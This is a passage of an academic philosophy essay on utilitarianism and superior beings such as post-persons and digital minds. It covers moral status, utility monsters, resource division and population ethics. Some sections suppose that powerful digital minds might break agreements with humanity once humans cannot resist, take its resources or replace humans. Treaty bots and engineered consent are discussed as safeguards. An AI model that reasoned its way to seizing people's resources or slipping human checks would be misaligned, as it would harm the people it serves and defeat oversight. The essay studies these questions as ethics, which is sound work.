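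Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's defense fails. Agar borrows from Douglas a distinction between two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement affects moral status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference, but large ones might. Agar's example of a weak threshold is a Spanish school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. The intermediate students vary a good deal but share a class, and a student who improves enough moves up. We think that people who reason better than others don't have a higher status, but this is consistent with either kind of threshold, so it doesn't show whether there is a status above ours.

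When engineers improve people gradually, a weak threshold raises the same difficulty as a species boundary. If the threshold is at 200, a mother who scores 199 has a multiplier of 1 and her daughter, who scores 201, has one of 3, so the same headache counts three times as much when the daughter has it. Believers in a strong threshold face a similar problem at the lower boundary of personhood, so they can't press this objection very hard. A utilitarian who gives everyone a multiplier of 1 avoids the problem.

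Kantians have a further reason to worry. Sparrow argues in *The perils of post persons* that what we accept as practical reasoning depends on our way of life and on the abilities we treat as a baseline. If most people were greatly enhanced, the baseline might rise, and an argument that now shows someone to be a reasonable adult might no longer be good enough.

DeGrazia himself would rather give up levels of moral status and say that all sentient beings have the same status, though their interests differ. This is close to the utilitarian view, and it appeals to him partly because post-persons wouldn't outrank us. Douglas sympathizes with the view but doesn't think that consequence counts in its favor. Enhanced beings might still have more and stronger interests than we do, and we might owe them more for that reason. And our dislike of having a lower status isn't evidence that we don't have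 one.

### The higher faculties without the feelings

Recent work on AI draws a different argument against utilitarians from the idea that personhood depends on reason. If persons must be sentient, then giving the faint feelings of a shrimp to a machine that reasons as well as we do but feels nothing would seem to raise it from the status of a chair to the highest status we recognize. *Artificial Persons* (2026) questions whether such a small change could justify such a large rise in status. It concludes that an AI system's apparent ability to be reasonable and rational matters more to the kind of status it should have than any slight subjectivity it shares with shrimp.

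This is a problem for someone who thinks that persons have a special status and that any degree of sentience is enough to meet the last requirement for it. A hedonistic utilitarian doesn't have to explain a leap in moral status, because on his view the machine only goes from having nothing at stake to having as much at stake as a shrimp.

### Agar's step beyond persons

Agar thinks it likely, not just possible, that there is a moral status higher than ours, at least as a level that some being could reach. He begins by observing that practical reasoning has no obvious limit. A speaker of English could in principle know every word and rule that the community of speakers knows, and nobody could know English better than that. But there are always more mathematical truths to discover, and Agar thinks practical reasoning is more like mathematics.

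Agar finds three moral statuses within the small range of minds we know. Rocks have a status of zero, sentient creatures such as sheep and toads count for something, and persons count for more. He argues that since an enormous range of possible minds lies above ours, it would be surprising if that range contained no further status. He compares this with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where we have to generalize from a single inhabited planet. He thinks his argument is stronger because he has three cases.

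However, each step from rocks to sheep to persons adds a new capacity, first feeling and then reasoning about what to do. If we expect the pattern to continue, we should expect the next status to come with another new capacity, not just more reasoning. A utilitarian will also deny that Agar has found three statuses, since utilitarians recognize a change in status from rocks to sheep but not from sheep to persons. For a utilitarian, the argument therefore rests on a single step, and the comparison with the search for extraterrestrials no longer favors Agar.

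Michael Hauskeller thinks talk of moral status is mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks have no status because they can't feel or think, so nothing we do to them can hurt or kill them. On this view, before we could say that superior beings have a higher status, we would first need to know what they could suffer or lose that we can't. A utilitarian would already count that as part of their welfare.

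Buchanan had asked why a status above ours is so difficult to describe. Agar replies that if a form of reasoning gives post-persons their status, we shouldn't expect to understand it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof, and someone who could work through the post-persons' reasoning, even clumsily, would already be a post-person. This explains how there could be a higher status that we can't describe, but Agar could give the same explanation if there were no such status.

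Agar suggests that we should defer to cognitively superior beings if they are sincere. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He thinks beings who reasoned much better than we do would probably recognize a status above personhood.

David Wasserman doubts both that they would reach this conclusion and that we would have good reason to accept it if they did. Agar relies on the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that moral truths are what we would agree on if we were fully rational and informed. But Wasserman points out that Smith's evidence is the gradual agreement on questions such as slavery, women's rights and democracy, which is very different from deferring to experts. Moral progress in these cases also meant giving up ranks that people had once taken for granted, which gives little reason to think that better reasoners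 will discover new ones.

Unlike the mathematician, who gains nothing if 0.999… equals 1, post-persons would gain a great deal if their interests counted for more. Their verdict could be biased even if it were sincere, since slave owners could sincerely believe that they were superior. We should take the verdict much more seriously if some superior beings reached it about beings superior to themselves.

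Buchanan also asked how anyone could rank above persons if persons are already inviolable. Agar answers with Jeff McMahan's proposal that inviolability comes in degrees. We might be permitted to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town, so even persons are not absolutely inviolable. Even if we may kill one person to save a thousand others, perhaps we may not kill one post-person to save a thousand persons. A higher status would therefore make sense on this view, though the argument doesn't show that any being would have it. Agar also argues that we shouldn't create post-persons, which is a separate question.

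### More of the same, or something new

Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might come to have superhuman standing. One is to have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. But we don't usually give people more consideration for having more of these things. We don't think, for example, that people with strong emotions deserve more than calmer people. A superior being might be far above a threshold that we have also passed. To outrank us, it would need so much more that the difference became one of kind. Otherwise, it would have the same formal status as us but get more in practice.

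A utilitarian will usually say that the superior being gets priority because it has more at stake. Schwitzgebel uses "standing" both for such a being and for one whose equal stakes count for more, but only the second has a higher status in Kagan and Agar's sense.

A superior being might also have a capacity that we can't imagine or understand. Schwitzgebel suggests that sea turtles may deserve some moral consideration because they feel pleasure and pain, but less than humans deserve because turtles can't consider and follow ethical norms. The unknown capacity could give the superior being a higher moral status than ours in the same way.

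A hedonist can reply that only pleasure and pain matter, so Z matters only if it affects them. Schwitzgebel accepts that someone who recognizes a single basis for moral standing can reply in this way. People who recognize several have no clear reason to think that humans have all of them. An ideal utilitarian is therefore more open to the idea that Z exists, but would probably count it as a good in the being's life, like knowledge or friendship. The being would then have more at stake, but its headaches would still count the same as ours.

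Someone who thinks that Z might raise a being's status could allow for the uncertainty by calculating an expected multiplier, but nobody has any evidence for the numbers this requires. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a superior being has Z, and that Z would multiply its status by 1,000. The expected multiplier is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11, so the being gets the painkiller even if its pain is only a tenth of the human's. But we can't estimate the effect of a capacity we can't describe, and it might equally make a being's pains matter less.

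### The being that splits and merges

Schwitzgebel's remaining route depends on how we count persons and doesn't require the being to have better capacities than ours. We normally know how many people are in a room, but digital minds might copy themselves, overlap and merge. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies at will and later merge again. If every person should get equal consideration, it is unclear whether the monster should get one share, a hundred or something in between, and Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no determinate answer. We might treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more consideration for others, which would be a partly superhuman standing. In *Strange Intelligence* (2026), Schwitzgebel adds that ethical systems based on individual rights need stable, countable persons.

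Utilitarians depend less on counting persons, because they add up welfare. Suppose the monster splits into 100 copies, each copy has a separate headache with a badness of 10, and then they all merge. The total badness is 1,000, whether we call the monster one person or 100. The monster's ability to split does not multiply the weight of its experiences, so a single headache of 10 after merging counts as 10, even if the monster remembers having been 100 copies.

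The monster could still gain by splitting at the right moment. Suppose it and 99 humans are about to share 100 slices of cake. Each would get 5 units of pleasure from a first slice and much less from a second, so a utilitarian gives them one slice each. If the monster first splits into 100 copies, there are 199 individuals who would each get 5 units from a slice. The total pleasure is the same whichever 100 of them get a slice, and a fair lottery would give the copies about half the cake. The copies' pleasures are real, so a utilitarian can't ignore them just because the monster split to get more cake.

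Counting experiences can also be as hard as counting persons. If two minds share the part that feels pain, it may be unclear whether there are two pains or one. Or suppose the monster runs the same program on 100 computers in perfect sync, and the program has a headache that amounts to 10 units of suffering. If each computer produces its own headache, the total is 1,000 units. If the computers together produce a single headache, the total is 10, and relieving a human headache of 20 units should come first. We might know everything about how the computers work and still not know which total is right.

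## When the interests of superior beings and humans conflict

Even if we knew how much each being feels, we would still have to decide who should get what. Suppose superior beings already exist, they have the same moral status as we do, and there isn't enough for everyone to have all they could use. If a superior being gains more than we do from each unit of food or electricity, a utilitarian has a reason to give it more. The worry is that the utilitarian may still have this reason however much the superior being already has.

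### Nozick's utility monster

Robert Nozick raised the worry in a few lines of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974). He imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than the others lose, and objected that utilitarians seem to have to feed us all to them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An act is right if no available alternative produces a greater total of welfare.
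2. There could be a being that always gains more from what others give up than they lose.
3. If it existed, it would therefore be right to sacrifice everyone else to it.
4. But that would not be right.
5. So the utilitarian principle is false.

Nozick argues against the view that only total welfare matters. He pictures a table with a row for each policy and a column for each organism. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the policy with the highest total. The argument works even if no utility monster exists, because the utilitarian principle is supposed to cover any possible situation. Someone who also cares about how welfare is distributed can accept the argument without giving up their view.

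A utility monster must always gain more welfare from extra resources than others would. A being that loves its first thousand cookies and is then full doesn't qualify, because the next cookie will do more good elsewhere. A monster doesn't need to be happy, since the definition depends on how much each extra unit of resources raises its welfare. A miserable being whose welfare rises steeply with resources would therefore qualify, but a blissful one that needs nothing would not.

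### Dividing a fixed stock

In the simplest case, a superior being gets 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of resources and a human gets 1, however much each already has. Moving one unit of resources from the human to the superior being adds 999 units of welfare to the total, so the total is highest when the superior being has everything. The same is true if the superior being gets only 1.01 units of welfare from each unit of resources.

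Usually, though, extra resources do less good the more one has. Suppose that a being with weight *w* and a share of *x* units has a welfare of *w* × ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of its share then adds the same amount of welfare, and one extra unit adds about *w*/*x*. If *w*/*x* is higher for one being than for another, moving a small amount of resources to the first being raises total welfare. The total is therefore highest when *w*/*x* is equal for everyone, which means that shares are proportional to weights.

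If a superior being has a weight of 1,000 and a human has a weight of 1, the superior being gets 1,000/1,001 of the stock, or about 99.9%. Against 1,000 humans it gets half, and each human gets 0.05%. Against eight billion humans it gets about 0.00001%, still a thousand times each human's share. One such being would barely reduce humanity's total share, but eight million of them would take half the stock.

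Under this formula, everyone gets something, because the value of an extra unit rises without limit as someone's share approaches zero. But real people who get too little food die, and more food then does them no good.

Suppose that a human needs 1 unit to stay alive. With more than that, a human's welfare is ln *x*. With less, the human dies and has a welfare of 0. If there is one human and the stock is 2,000 units, the logarithmic rule gives the human about 2 units. A life on 2 units is worth 0.69, but the superior being would gain 1.00 from those units, so total welfare is higher if the human dies. If the stock is 10,000 units, the human gets about 10 units and has a life worth 2.30. The superior being would still gain only about 1.00 by taking them, so the human should live.

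The same reasoning applies with more people. When shares are proportional to weights, an extra unit adds 1/*x* to the welfare of whoever receives it, where *x* is a human's share. Keeping one more human alive takes *x* units from the others and so lowers their combined welfare by about *x* × 1/*x* = 1 unit. This raises the total only if ln *x* is above 1, meaning each human has more than about 2.72 units. The table shows the division with the highest total for one superior being and 1,000 humans.

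| Stock | Humans left alive | Each survivor's share | Superior being's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | – | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | about 104 | 2.72 | about 2,718 |
| 5,000 | about 839 | 2.72 | about 2,718 |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

No humans should be left if the stock is smaller than about 2.72 times the superior beings' combined weight. An increase in the number of superior beings can therefore threaten humans even when the stock is large. With a stock of a million units and one superior being, each of the 1,000 humans gets 500 units. With 366 copies of that being, each with the same weight as the original, all the humans should still live, on less than 3 units each, but with 368 copies none of them should.

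These figures assume that life on the smallest ration is barely worth living. If it were worth 5 units instead of 0, a single human facing a single superior being should live whenever the stock was above about 200 units. A utilitarian would also count the fear of those waiting to die and the grief of anyone who loved them. These considerations change when humans should die for superior beings, but they don't rule it out, because some superior being, or some number of them, could always gain more than the humans and their loved ones would lose.

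### Three replies

Derek Parfit thought Nozick's utility monster was deeply impossible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he pointed out that a tiny part of the monster's resources could relieve the misery of billions of people. Letting the monster keep that part too would maximize total well-being only if its life were millions of times as much worth living as the best life we know of. He thought we can't imagine such a life even dimly, and that this casts doubt on the example.

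The logarithmic model partly supports Parfit, since a single being would need a weight of eight billion to receive half the world's resources. But Parfit was thinking about how good the monster's life is, whereas the division of resources depends on how much it gains from the next unit. He also thought an enormous population could produce the same result, and called the population of the Repugnant Conclusion another utility monster, one that we can easily imagine.

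Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, replies by changing the monster. On this reading, Nozick's example differs from other complaints about sacrifice because it seems absurd to let one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's. So Chappell imagines a being that can't die and has been in agony for an arbitrarily long time. Anything in a large pile of unowned resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. Giving it the whole pile doesn't seem at all absurd.

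The monster starts in agony, rather than gaining a great many happy years, because Chappell thinks happiness might have a ceiling, while nothing similar limits how bad endless torture can be. The argument for a ceiling is that most people would think it foolish to trade a guaranteed fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death, which suggests that later good years add less to a life than earlier ones.

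The case is harder when people already own the resources. Suppose humanity has only a few years left anyway, and ending humanity early would save the monster from centuries of torment. Chappell admits it is much less obvious that we should do so, but considers the utilitarian verdict defensible and suspects that critics are favoring whoever holds the resources at the start.

Even if one individual can outweigh everybody, the happy monster seems very different from the tortured one. This may be because we picture a creature only somewhat happier than we are, and correctly judge that feeding everyone to it would be a terrible waste. Or it may be because we give priority to the worse off, a view called prioritarianism, which favors the tortured monster and counts against the happy one.

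The appeal to priority explains the intuition well, but Smart can't accept it. A strict act-utilitarian must give the happy monster the same resources as the tortured one if both would gain equally. Priority is also less reassuring than it looks because, as Chappell notes, citing Theron Pummer, prioritarians might have to impose great harms on everyone else to give the slightest relief to someone sufficiently worse off than the rest of us.

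Utilitarians can also reply that our horror at the monster is a human bias, since we would be the ones sacrificed. Nozick offers some support for this. He describes visitors who pass through all our stages of moral development as children, then through fourteen more, and who say they can now see that it is permissible to sacrifice us for their well-being. Our morality may forbid anyone to sacrifice a human being, or it may forbid this only when it is done for the sake of other humans. Both rules give the same answer in every case people have faced, so our experience gives us little reason to choose between them.

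But bias can't be the whole explanation, because we can consider cases in which humans aren't the losers. If one species on a distant planet turned food into welfare a thousand times as efficiently as another, many people would still be uneasy about the efficient species letting the other starve. Nozick also considers a case in which humans would profit. If people always gained far more from eating animals than the animals lost, maximizing the total happiness of humans and animals would almost always favor sacrificing the animals, and he thought we might feel that this made them too subordinate to us.

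### If engineers can build one

*How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) applies the example to robots capable of superhuman pleasure, for whose benefit some moral systems might require us to impoverish or even torture ourselves. If engineers can build such robots, Parfit's reply is the first to fail, because nobody needs to imagine a robot's life from the inside to measure how its welfare responds to electricity, supposing anyone finds a way to measure welfare. If each robot's welfare has a ceiling, the owners can build another robot when one reaches it.

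Chappell's example of a tortured monster still shows that one being's interests can outweigh everyone else's. A utilitarian needs more than this, because engineered superior beings might already be blissful and able to become more so. And if a machine were in agony, we would want to change its design before we gave up our food. The charge that we are judging in our own favor still applies, and it matters more because these beings could be built. This charge weakens the evidence against utilitarianism, but it doesn't give anyone a positive reason to accept the sacrifice.

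*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta 2021) distinguishes many breeds of monster and finds some probably acceptable and others monstrous. That seems the right conclusion about engineered beings too. What remains of Nozick's objection is the discomfort of taking necessities from people who have little to give luxuries to beings who have a lot. A utilitarian can deny that this discomfort is good evidence, but not that utilitarianism sometimes requires the transfer. Smart felt a similar discomfort about framing an innocent man to prevent a riot.

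### The 99.99% compromise

Shulman and Bostrom reach the same result as Nozick, but call the beings "super-beneficiaries" rather than monsters. If such beings exist and everyone complies perfectly, they write, a simple utilitarian ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They also note that very little would be lost by stopping just short of this. The table scores their three policies out of 100. The 99.99 and the 90 are their estimates, and the zeros are simplifications.

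| Policy | Score for a total utilitarian | Score from an ordinary human standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0 | 100 |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99 | 90 or more |

The claim that humans with 0.01% of all wealth would be 90% as well off as they would be with everything relies on the astronomical wealth that digital minds could produce, which would make 0.01% far more than humanity owns today. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this doesn't yet explain the 90% figure. Presumably the idea is that, beyond some point, more wealth hardly helps anyone.

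For humans to keep 90% of their welfare under the compromise, extra resources would have to stop helping them quite soon. On the logarithmic formula, dividing a person's share by 10,000 always removes about 9.2 units of welfare. That is a tenth of their welfare only if they would otherwise have had 92 units, which requires 10^40 times the ration they need to survive. With a trillion rations each, people who accepted the compromise would keep two thirds of their welfare. The 90% figure is more believable if human welfare levels off faster than the formula implies, and it may, since one body and brain can enjoy only a limited amount. But the same critic observes that Bostrom once suggested there might be expensive new ways for humans to reach very high levels of well-being.

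Two thirds is still much better than extinction, so the case for compromise doesn't depend on the exact figure. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest several minimum shares for humanity, though they think the case weakens as the share grows. At the least, everybody should have access to a fantastically good life. More ambitiously, each person might get a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or about 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. The largest share they mention is around 10% for humanity as a whole, which a total utilitarian would consider a thousand times as great a loss as the original 0.01%.

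### Doubt and bargaining

One reason to accept the compromise is that we may be wrong about ethics. Suppose someone assigns probability *p* to total utilitarianism and 1 − *p* to a view on which only humans matter. Using the scores in the table, the expected score is 100*p* for giving everything to super-beneficiaries, 100(1 − *p*) for giving everything to humans, and 99.99*p* + 90(1 − *p*) for the compromise. The compromise scores highest when *p* is between about 9% and 99.99%, so almost anyone with serious doubts should choose it.

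This calculation scores outcomes from 0 to 100 on both views, which assumes that the stakes are equal. A utilitarian might object that far more is at stake if utilitarianism is true. Suppose that, on utilitarianism, the super-beneficiaries would get a trillion units of welfare from all the resources, so 0.01% of the resources is worth 100 million units to them. Suppose also that, on the other view, humanity's small share is worth 900,000 units. Even someone who gave utilitarianism only a 1% chance would then expect sharing to lose 1 million units and gain only 891,000. This is the same problem of fanaticism as before, applied to moral theories instead of sentient machines.

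There is no generally accepted way to compare the stakes of different moral theories. Shulman and Bostrom say that some methods favor spending everything on creating super-beneficiaries even if this is probably a mistake, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans. Their preference is reasonable, because a method handles moral uncertainty poorly if it lets one theory determine every decision just because the stakes would be enormous if that theory were true.

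Smart can't use this argument in quite the same form because he is a non-cognitivist, and on that view ultimate principles can't be mistaken. But his attitudes can still conflict, as they did over the innocent man. Someone who feels both generalized benevolence and an attachment to humanity may prefer an outcome that nearly satisfies both attitudes to one that completely frustrates either. Someone whose only ultimate attitude is generalized benevolence doesn't have this reason to compromise.

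A total utilitarian may still have a reason to bargain. Suppose that humans and super-beneficiaries are about to fight over all the resources, and the super-beneficiaries have a probability *q* of winning. The total utilitarian values the fight at 100*q* and the compromise at 99.99, so he should prefer the compromise unless the super-beneficiaries are more than 99.99% sure to win. Humans should prefer it if their chance of winning is below 90%. If the fight would destroy some of the resources, both sides have even more reason to settle.

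The deal is attractive because the outcome is uncertain, and the weaker side's protection depends on that uncertainty. Shulman and Bostrom warn that dividing resources purely by bargaining power comes close to saying that might makes right. An agreement reached while humans still control the power stations would also look very different to the super-beneficiaries once the stations are in their hands.

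### Can a strict utilitarian keep the bargain?

Suppose the compromise has held for a century. The super-beneficiaries are now so powerful that humans couldn't resist them, and taking humanity's 0.01% would do more good than leaving it. Leaving it would then fail Smart's test of a right act, which is that no available alternative has better consequences, even though a total utilitarian may find 99.99% very close to 100%. If the total would be a trillion lives, the missing 0.01% is 100 million lives, which no utilitarian should dismiss.

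For a utilitarian, a promise matters only through its effects. Smart discusses a man who promises someone dying on a desert island to give his gold to a jockey club. Nobody else knows of the promise, and when the man gets home he gives the gold to a hospital instead. Smart thinks he does the right thing. A super-beneficiary that agreed with Smart would break its agreement with us as soon as its gain from doing so outweighed the damage.

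A strict utilitarian often has reason to keep such a bargain. Other species or super-beneficiaries might be watching, and if it broke its word and lost their trust, it could lose far more than the 0.01% at stake. But once there is nobody left whose cooperation matters, it has no further reason to keep the bargain.

He might therefore want to bind himself in advance. If humans will sign an agreement only with someone who can't later back out, giving up the ability to back out produces the best consequences, and Smart would commend it. Digital minds could perhaps bind themselves literally. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that permanently enforce an agreement and that both parties help to design or inspect. If the weaker party designs the bot and the stronger one checks it, the stronger party has fewer chances to hide a loophole. The method fails if the weaker party can't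 design a capable enough bot, which is a real danger when the other side is far more intelligent.

Another possibility is a large majority of digital minds who want to keep the arrangement and who design their successors to want it too. One can reasonably object to arranging someone's consent before they exist. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a programmer may have no neutral set of desires to fall back on, and that it might be possible to add respect for humans without causing inner conflict. A utilitarian cares mainly about how the resulting minds fare. In their later paper, Shulman and Bostrom say that engineered consent does not make it acceptable to create a miserable mind.

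They also ask whether it would be permissible to enforce such an arrangement when it isn't the best use of resources. They compare it to protecting minorities at considerable expense, including the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison suggests that the arrangement wouldn't be outrageous by ordinary standards, but it doesn't show that a strict utilitarian would approve, since a utilitarian would ask in each case what else the money could do.

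### Basic income, votes and copies

Superior beings might strain institutions that have nothing to do with utilitarianism long before anyone proposes to hand over all resources. One example is a universal basic income for people whom AI has put out of work. Suppose the annual budget is 1,000 units, and a human needs 1 unit a year to live while a digital mind needs 0.01. With 500 humans and 500 digital minds, an equal payment gives everyone 1 unit. If the number of digital minds rises to 50,000, the payment falls to about 0.02 units, which is twice what a digital mind needs but far too little to keep a human alive.

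*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique of Shulman and Bostrom, answers this well by pointing out that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and that few people consider that unfair. If the state divided 1,000 units according to need, 500 humans would receive 500 units, 50,000 digital minds would share the other 500, and everyone would live.

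A simple utilitarian may still object, because the unit that keeps one human alive would keep 100 digital minds alive. If their lives are as good as ours and somebody has to go without, he will favor the digital minds. Payment according to need also becomes unaffordable if there are more than 50,000 digital minds.

That limit might not be far away. In *New in Draft* (2026), an excerpt from *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel considers letting AI persons duplicate themselves only once a year. Their population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. Starting from 1,000, it would pass 50,000 in the sixth year.

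A basic income therefore seems to require some restriction on copying, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of the digital clan suggested. The restriction need not apply only to machines. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could pour garden waste into a reactor and produce a baby every few minutes. We would probably ration permits, or make would-be parents deposit enough money to support the child. Such laws are fair to digital minds who can copy themselves if they would be fair to humans who could reproduce this quickly.

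Copying would disrupt elections too. Schwitzgebel imagines a rich "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates of himself in time to register to vote. The duplicates are adults with opinions of their own, so it is hard to deny them citizenship. A seven-year wait, typical for immigrants, would only postpone the problem for a few elections. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share one vote with them. This would remove the incentive to make copies for political gain, but each duplicate would have only a millionth of a vote, even though bad laws could harm it as much as anyone else.

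Similar trouble arises if we aren't sure that the voters are persons. Under one proposal in *Debatable AI Persons*, a being's rights would be proportional to our confidence that it is a person. At 10% confidence, each would have a tenth of a vote, so ten million of them would still have the voting power of a million humans. People would also keep arguing about whether 10% was the right figure.

We could instead protect human incomes and votes by openly favoring humans, out of loyalty to our species or because we are socially closer to each other. But a digital mind that runs the local clinic may be socially closer to us than a human stranger on another continent. We also couldn't justify keeping the larger share by pointing out that we made the other beings. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if an AI is like us in every morally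 relevant respect, our having created it doesn't appreciably reduce what we owe it.

For a utilitarian, votes are a means of protecting welfare, so they needn't be allotted one per individual. A constitution could guarantee humans a fixed share of resources and let the digital majority decide almost everything else. It could also give digital minds rights against deletion and abuse that no human majority could repeal. These guarantees would have to bind whichever side was more numerous or powerful at the time.

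### Why a utilitarian might want fixed rules

An act-utilitarian has several reasons to support stable rules that guarantee both humans and superior beings a minimum share, even if another division would sometimes do slightly more good. He doesn't have to keep recalculating what everyone should get.

The most obvious problem with giving more to whoever gains more is that nobody can measure welfare well enough. Every group would have an interest in exaggerating its capacity for joy and suffering, and superior beings might be very good at it. The policy would also reward people for building needier minds. A company that wanted more electricity could design machines that suffered terribly without it. Fixed shares for each group would remove this incentive, because a group would not get more resources by making its members needier.

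Insecurity also does harm. People who expect to lose everything as soon as something more efficient comes along will try to prevent superior beings from existing, or attack them while they are weak. Social life among digital minds might also move very fast. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions were as frequent in digital time as they have been in ours, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. For minds running 1,000 times as fast as ours, one upheaval per century of digital time would mean about 800 in an 80-year human lifetime.

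The rules would protect superior beings too. Early on, humans would own the computers, and could imprison, copy or torment the minds running on them without anyone noticing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society would need something like child protection services for these minds, with the power to inspect private machines. A digital inspector could look for crimes and then forget everything else it had seen.

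However, these reasons are about what usually happens. If it were clear that breaking a rule would do more good overall, Smart would have to break it or be guilty of rule worship. Reducing Suffering's *I'm Not Speciesist; I'm Just Utilitarian* adds that utilitarians have good reasons to act as if people had inviolable rights, but that many of these reasons apply only within human society. For example, people will stop going to the doctor if they learn that doctors sometimes kill patients for their organs, but cows won't learn from the news that other cows are being killed.

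Superior beings might stand to us as we stand to cows. They might know our capacity for welfare better than we do, so they wouldn't need a rule to guard against mistakes. They could perhaps take our resources without frightening us beforehand, and they would have no reason to fear our revenge. Most of the indirect reasons for leaving us our share would then no longer apply.

One reason to protect humans would last longer, because it doesn't depend on our strength. Engineers, or the superior beings themselves, may build minds that are more efficient still, and today's superior beings would then lose out under a rule that lets the more efficient take everything. Shulman and Bostrom expect obsolete digital minds to be replaced frequently if nothing prevents it. A superior being that might be obsolete next year has good reason to support a rule that protects those who have fallen behind, and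 to be seen following it in how it treats us. It would lose that reason if it became certain that nothing would ever surpass it.

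## Whether to create superior beings, and whether they may replace us

The simplest way to prevent conflicts between humans and superior beings is never to create such beings. Whether a utilitarian should want that depends on what he thinks is good in itself and whether he thinks adding a happy life to the world does any good.

### Making people more intelligent

Smart begins with the case of harmless selective breeding within our own species, where the only question is whether a more intelligent human race would be better. An ideal utilitarian may say yes because he values more intelligent states of mind for their own sake. A hedonist can agree only if intelligence has good effects. He might think that stupidity is the main cause of wars and poverty, or that intelligent people have more ways of enjoying themselves.

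Both of the hedonist's reasons are open to doubt. Very intelligent people built the atom bomb, and someone who enjoys both chess and football may get no more pleasure than someone who enjoys only football. Suppose the program lowered everyone's pleasure from 10 units to 9, because cleverer people worried more, but raised the quality of their pleasures by a fifth. A hedonist would reject the program, but a quasi-ideal utilitarian would count 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 units and accept it.

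Selective breeding also raises a difficulty because it changes which children are born, whereas better schools make existing children cleverer. The clever children born through a breeding program aren't better off than they would have been without it, because they wouldn't have existed. The same is true of a machine built from scratch.

### Three views of new lives

On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, so adding a happy life is an improvement if that life contains more welfare than others lose as a result. On the average view, the best outcome has the most welfare per individual. On person-affecting views, an act can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy,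 not making happy people."

Smart asks whether we would be indifferent between a universe of one million happy beings and one of two million equally happy beings. He prefers the larger one, but wouldn't know how to argue with someone who didn't. He adds that this doesn't commit him to approving of explosive population growth, because people on an overcrowded planet are less happy.

Suppose there are 10 humans, each with a welfare of 10. Engineers can add 10 superior beings with a welfare of 100 each, but sharing resources with them will lower each human's welfare to 6. Or they can kill the humans painlessly and use all the resources to support 20 superior beings. Each figure covers the rest of an individual's life, so killing a human reduces that figure from 10 to 0.

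| Outcome | Total welfare | Average welfare | Change for existing humans | Human welfare only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Humans and superior beings | 1,060 | 53 | −40 | 60 |
| Superior beings alone | 2,000 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

On both the total and the average view, replacing the humans is best and leaving them alone is worst. Person-affecting views and an exclusive species ethics reverse this ranking, for different reasons. Person-affecting views give no reason to create the superior beings, because beings who are never created don't miss the happiness they would have had. Under an exclusive species ethics, their happiness wouldn't count even if they already existed. A species ethics that only discounts their welfare can favor sharing. If a superior being's welfare has a weight of 0.05, sharing scores 60 + 50 = 110, while the other two outcomes score 100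 each.

The total and average views agree here only because the superior beings are so happy. Adding them raises the total if each has a welfare above 4, but raises the average only if each has a welfare above 14. At 12 each, they would be happier than any of the humans, but the average would still fall from 10 to 9.

The average view can also imply that we should kill people even when no one benefits. Suppose the humans and superior beings already live together, and someone painlessly kills the humans and leaves their resources unused. The total falls from 1,060 to 1,000, but the average rises from 53 to 100. A defender of the average view can avoid this implication by averaging over everyone who ever lives, because shortening the humans' lives would then lower the average.

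The total view has a similar problem, because it would also favor replacing 10 humans at welfare level 10 with 10 other humans at level 11, if that caused no fear or grief. Smart raises a similar question when he asks whether universal euthanasia would be right if medicine could prolong life indefinitely. He doesn't answer, but a total utilitarian would have to ask whether the people who replaced us would be happier than we were.

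A strict person-affecting view would rule out such replacements, but it also implies, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for people who don't exist yet. A weaker view gives existing people extra weight. In the example, the humans lose 40 units and the superior beings gain 1,000, so under this view we should still add the superior beings unless a unit for an existing person counts more than 25 times as much as a unit for a new one.

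Other person-affecting views are asymmetric, giving us no reason to create happy lives but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. If one of the 10 superior beings would be miserable, someone with such a view would count that misery against the project and ignore the happiness of the other nine. On some versions, happy lives can offset miserable ones, so we should keep the future's total welfare above zero but needn't raise it further.

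### Agar's case against creation

Person-affecting views protect humans only until the superior beings exist. From then on, those beings' gains count in full, and they may have the best claim to scarce resources. Someone who foresees this has a reason not to create them.

Agar thinks post-persons are possible and gives an argument of this kind against making any. He assumes that they would always treat us as we deserve, but thinks we would still suffer because we would deserve less protection than we do now.

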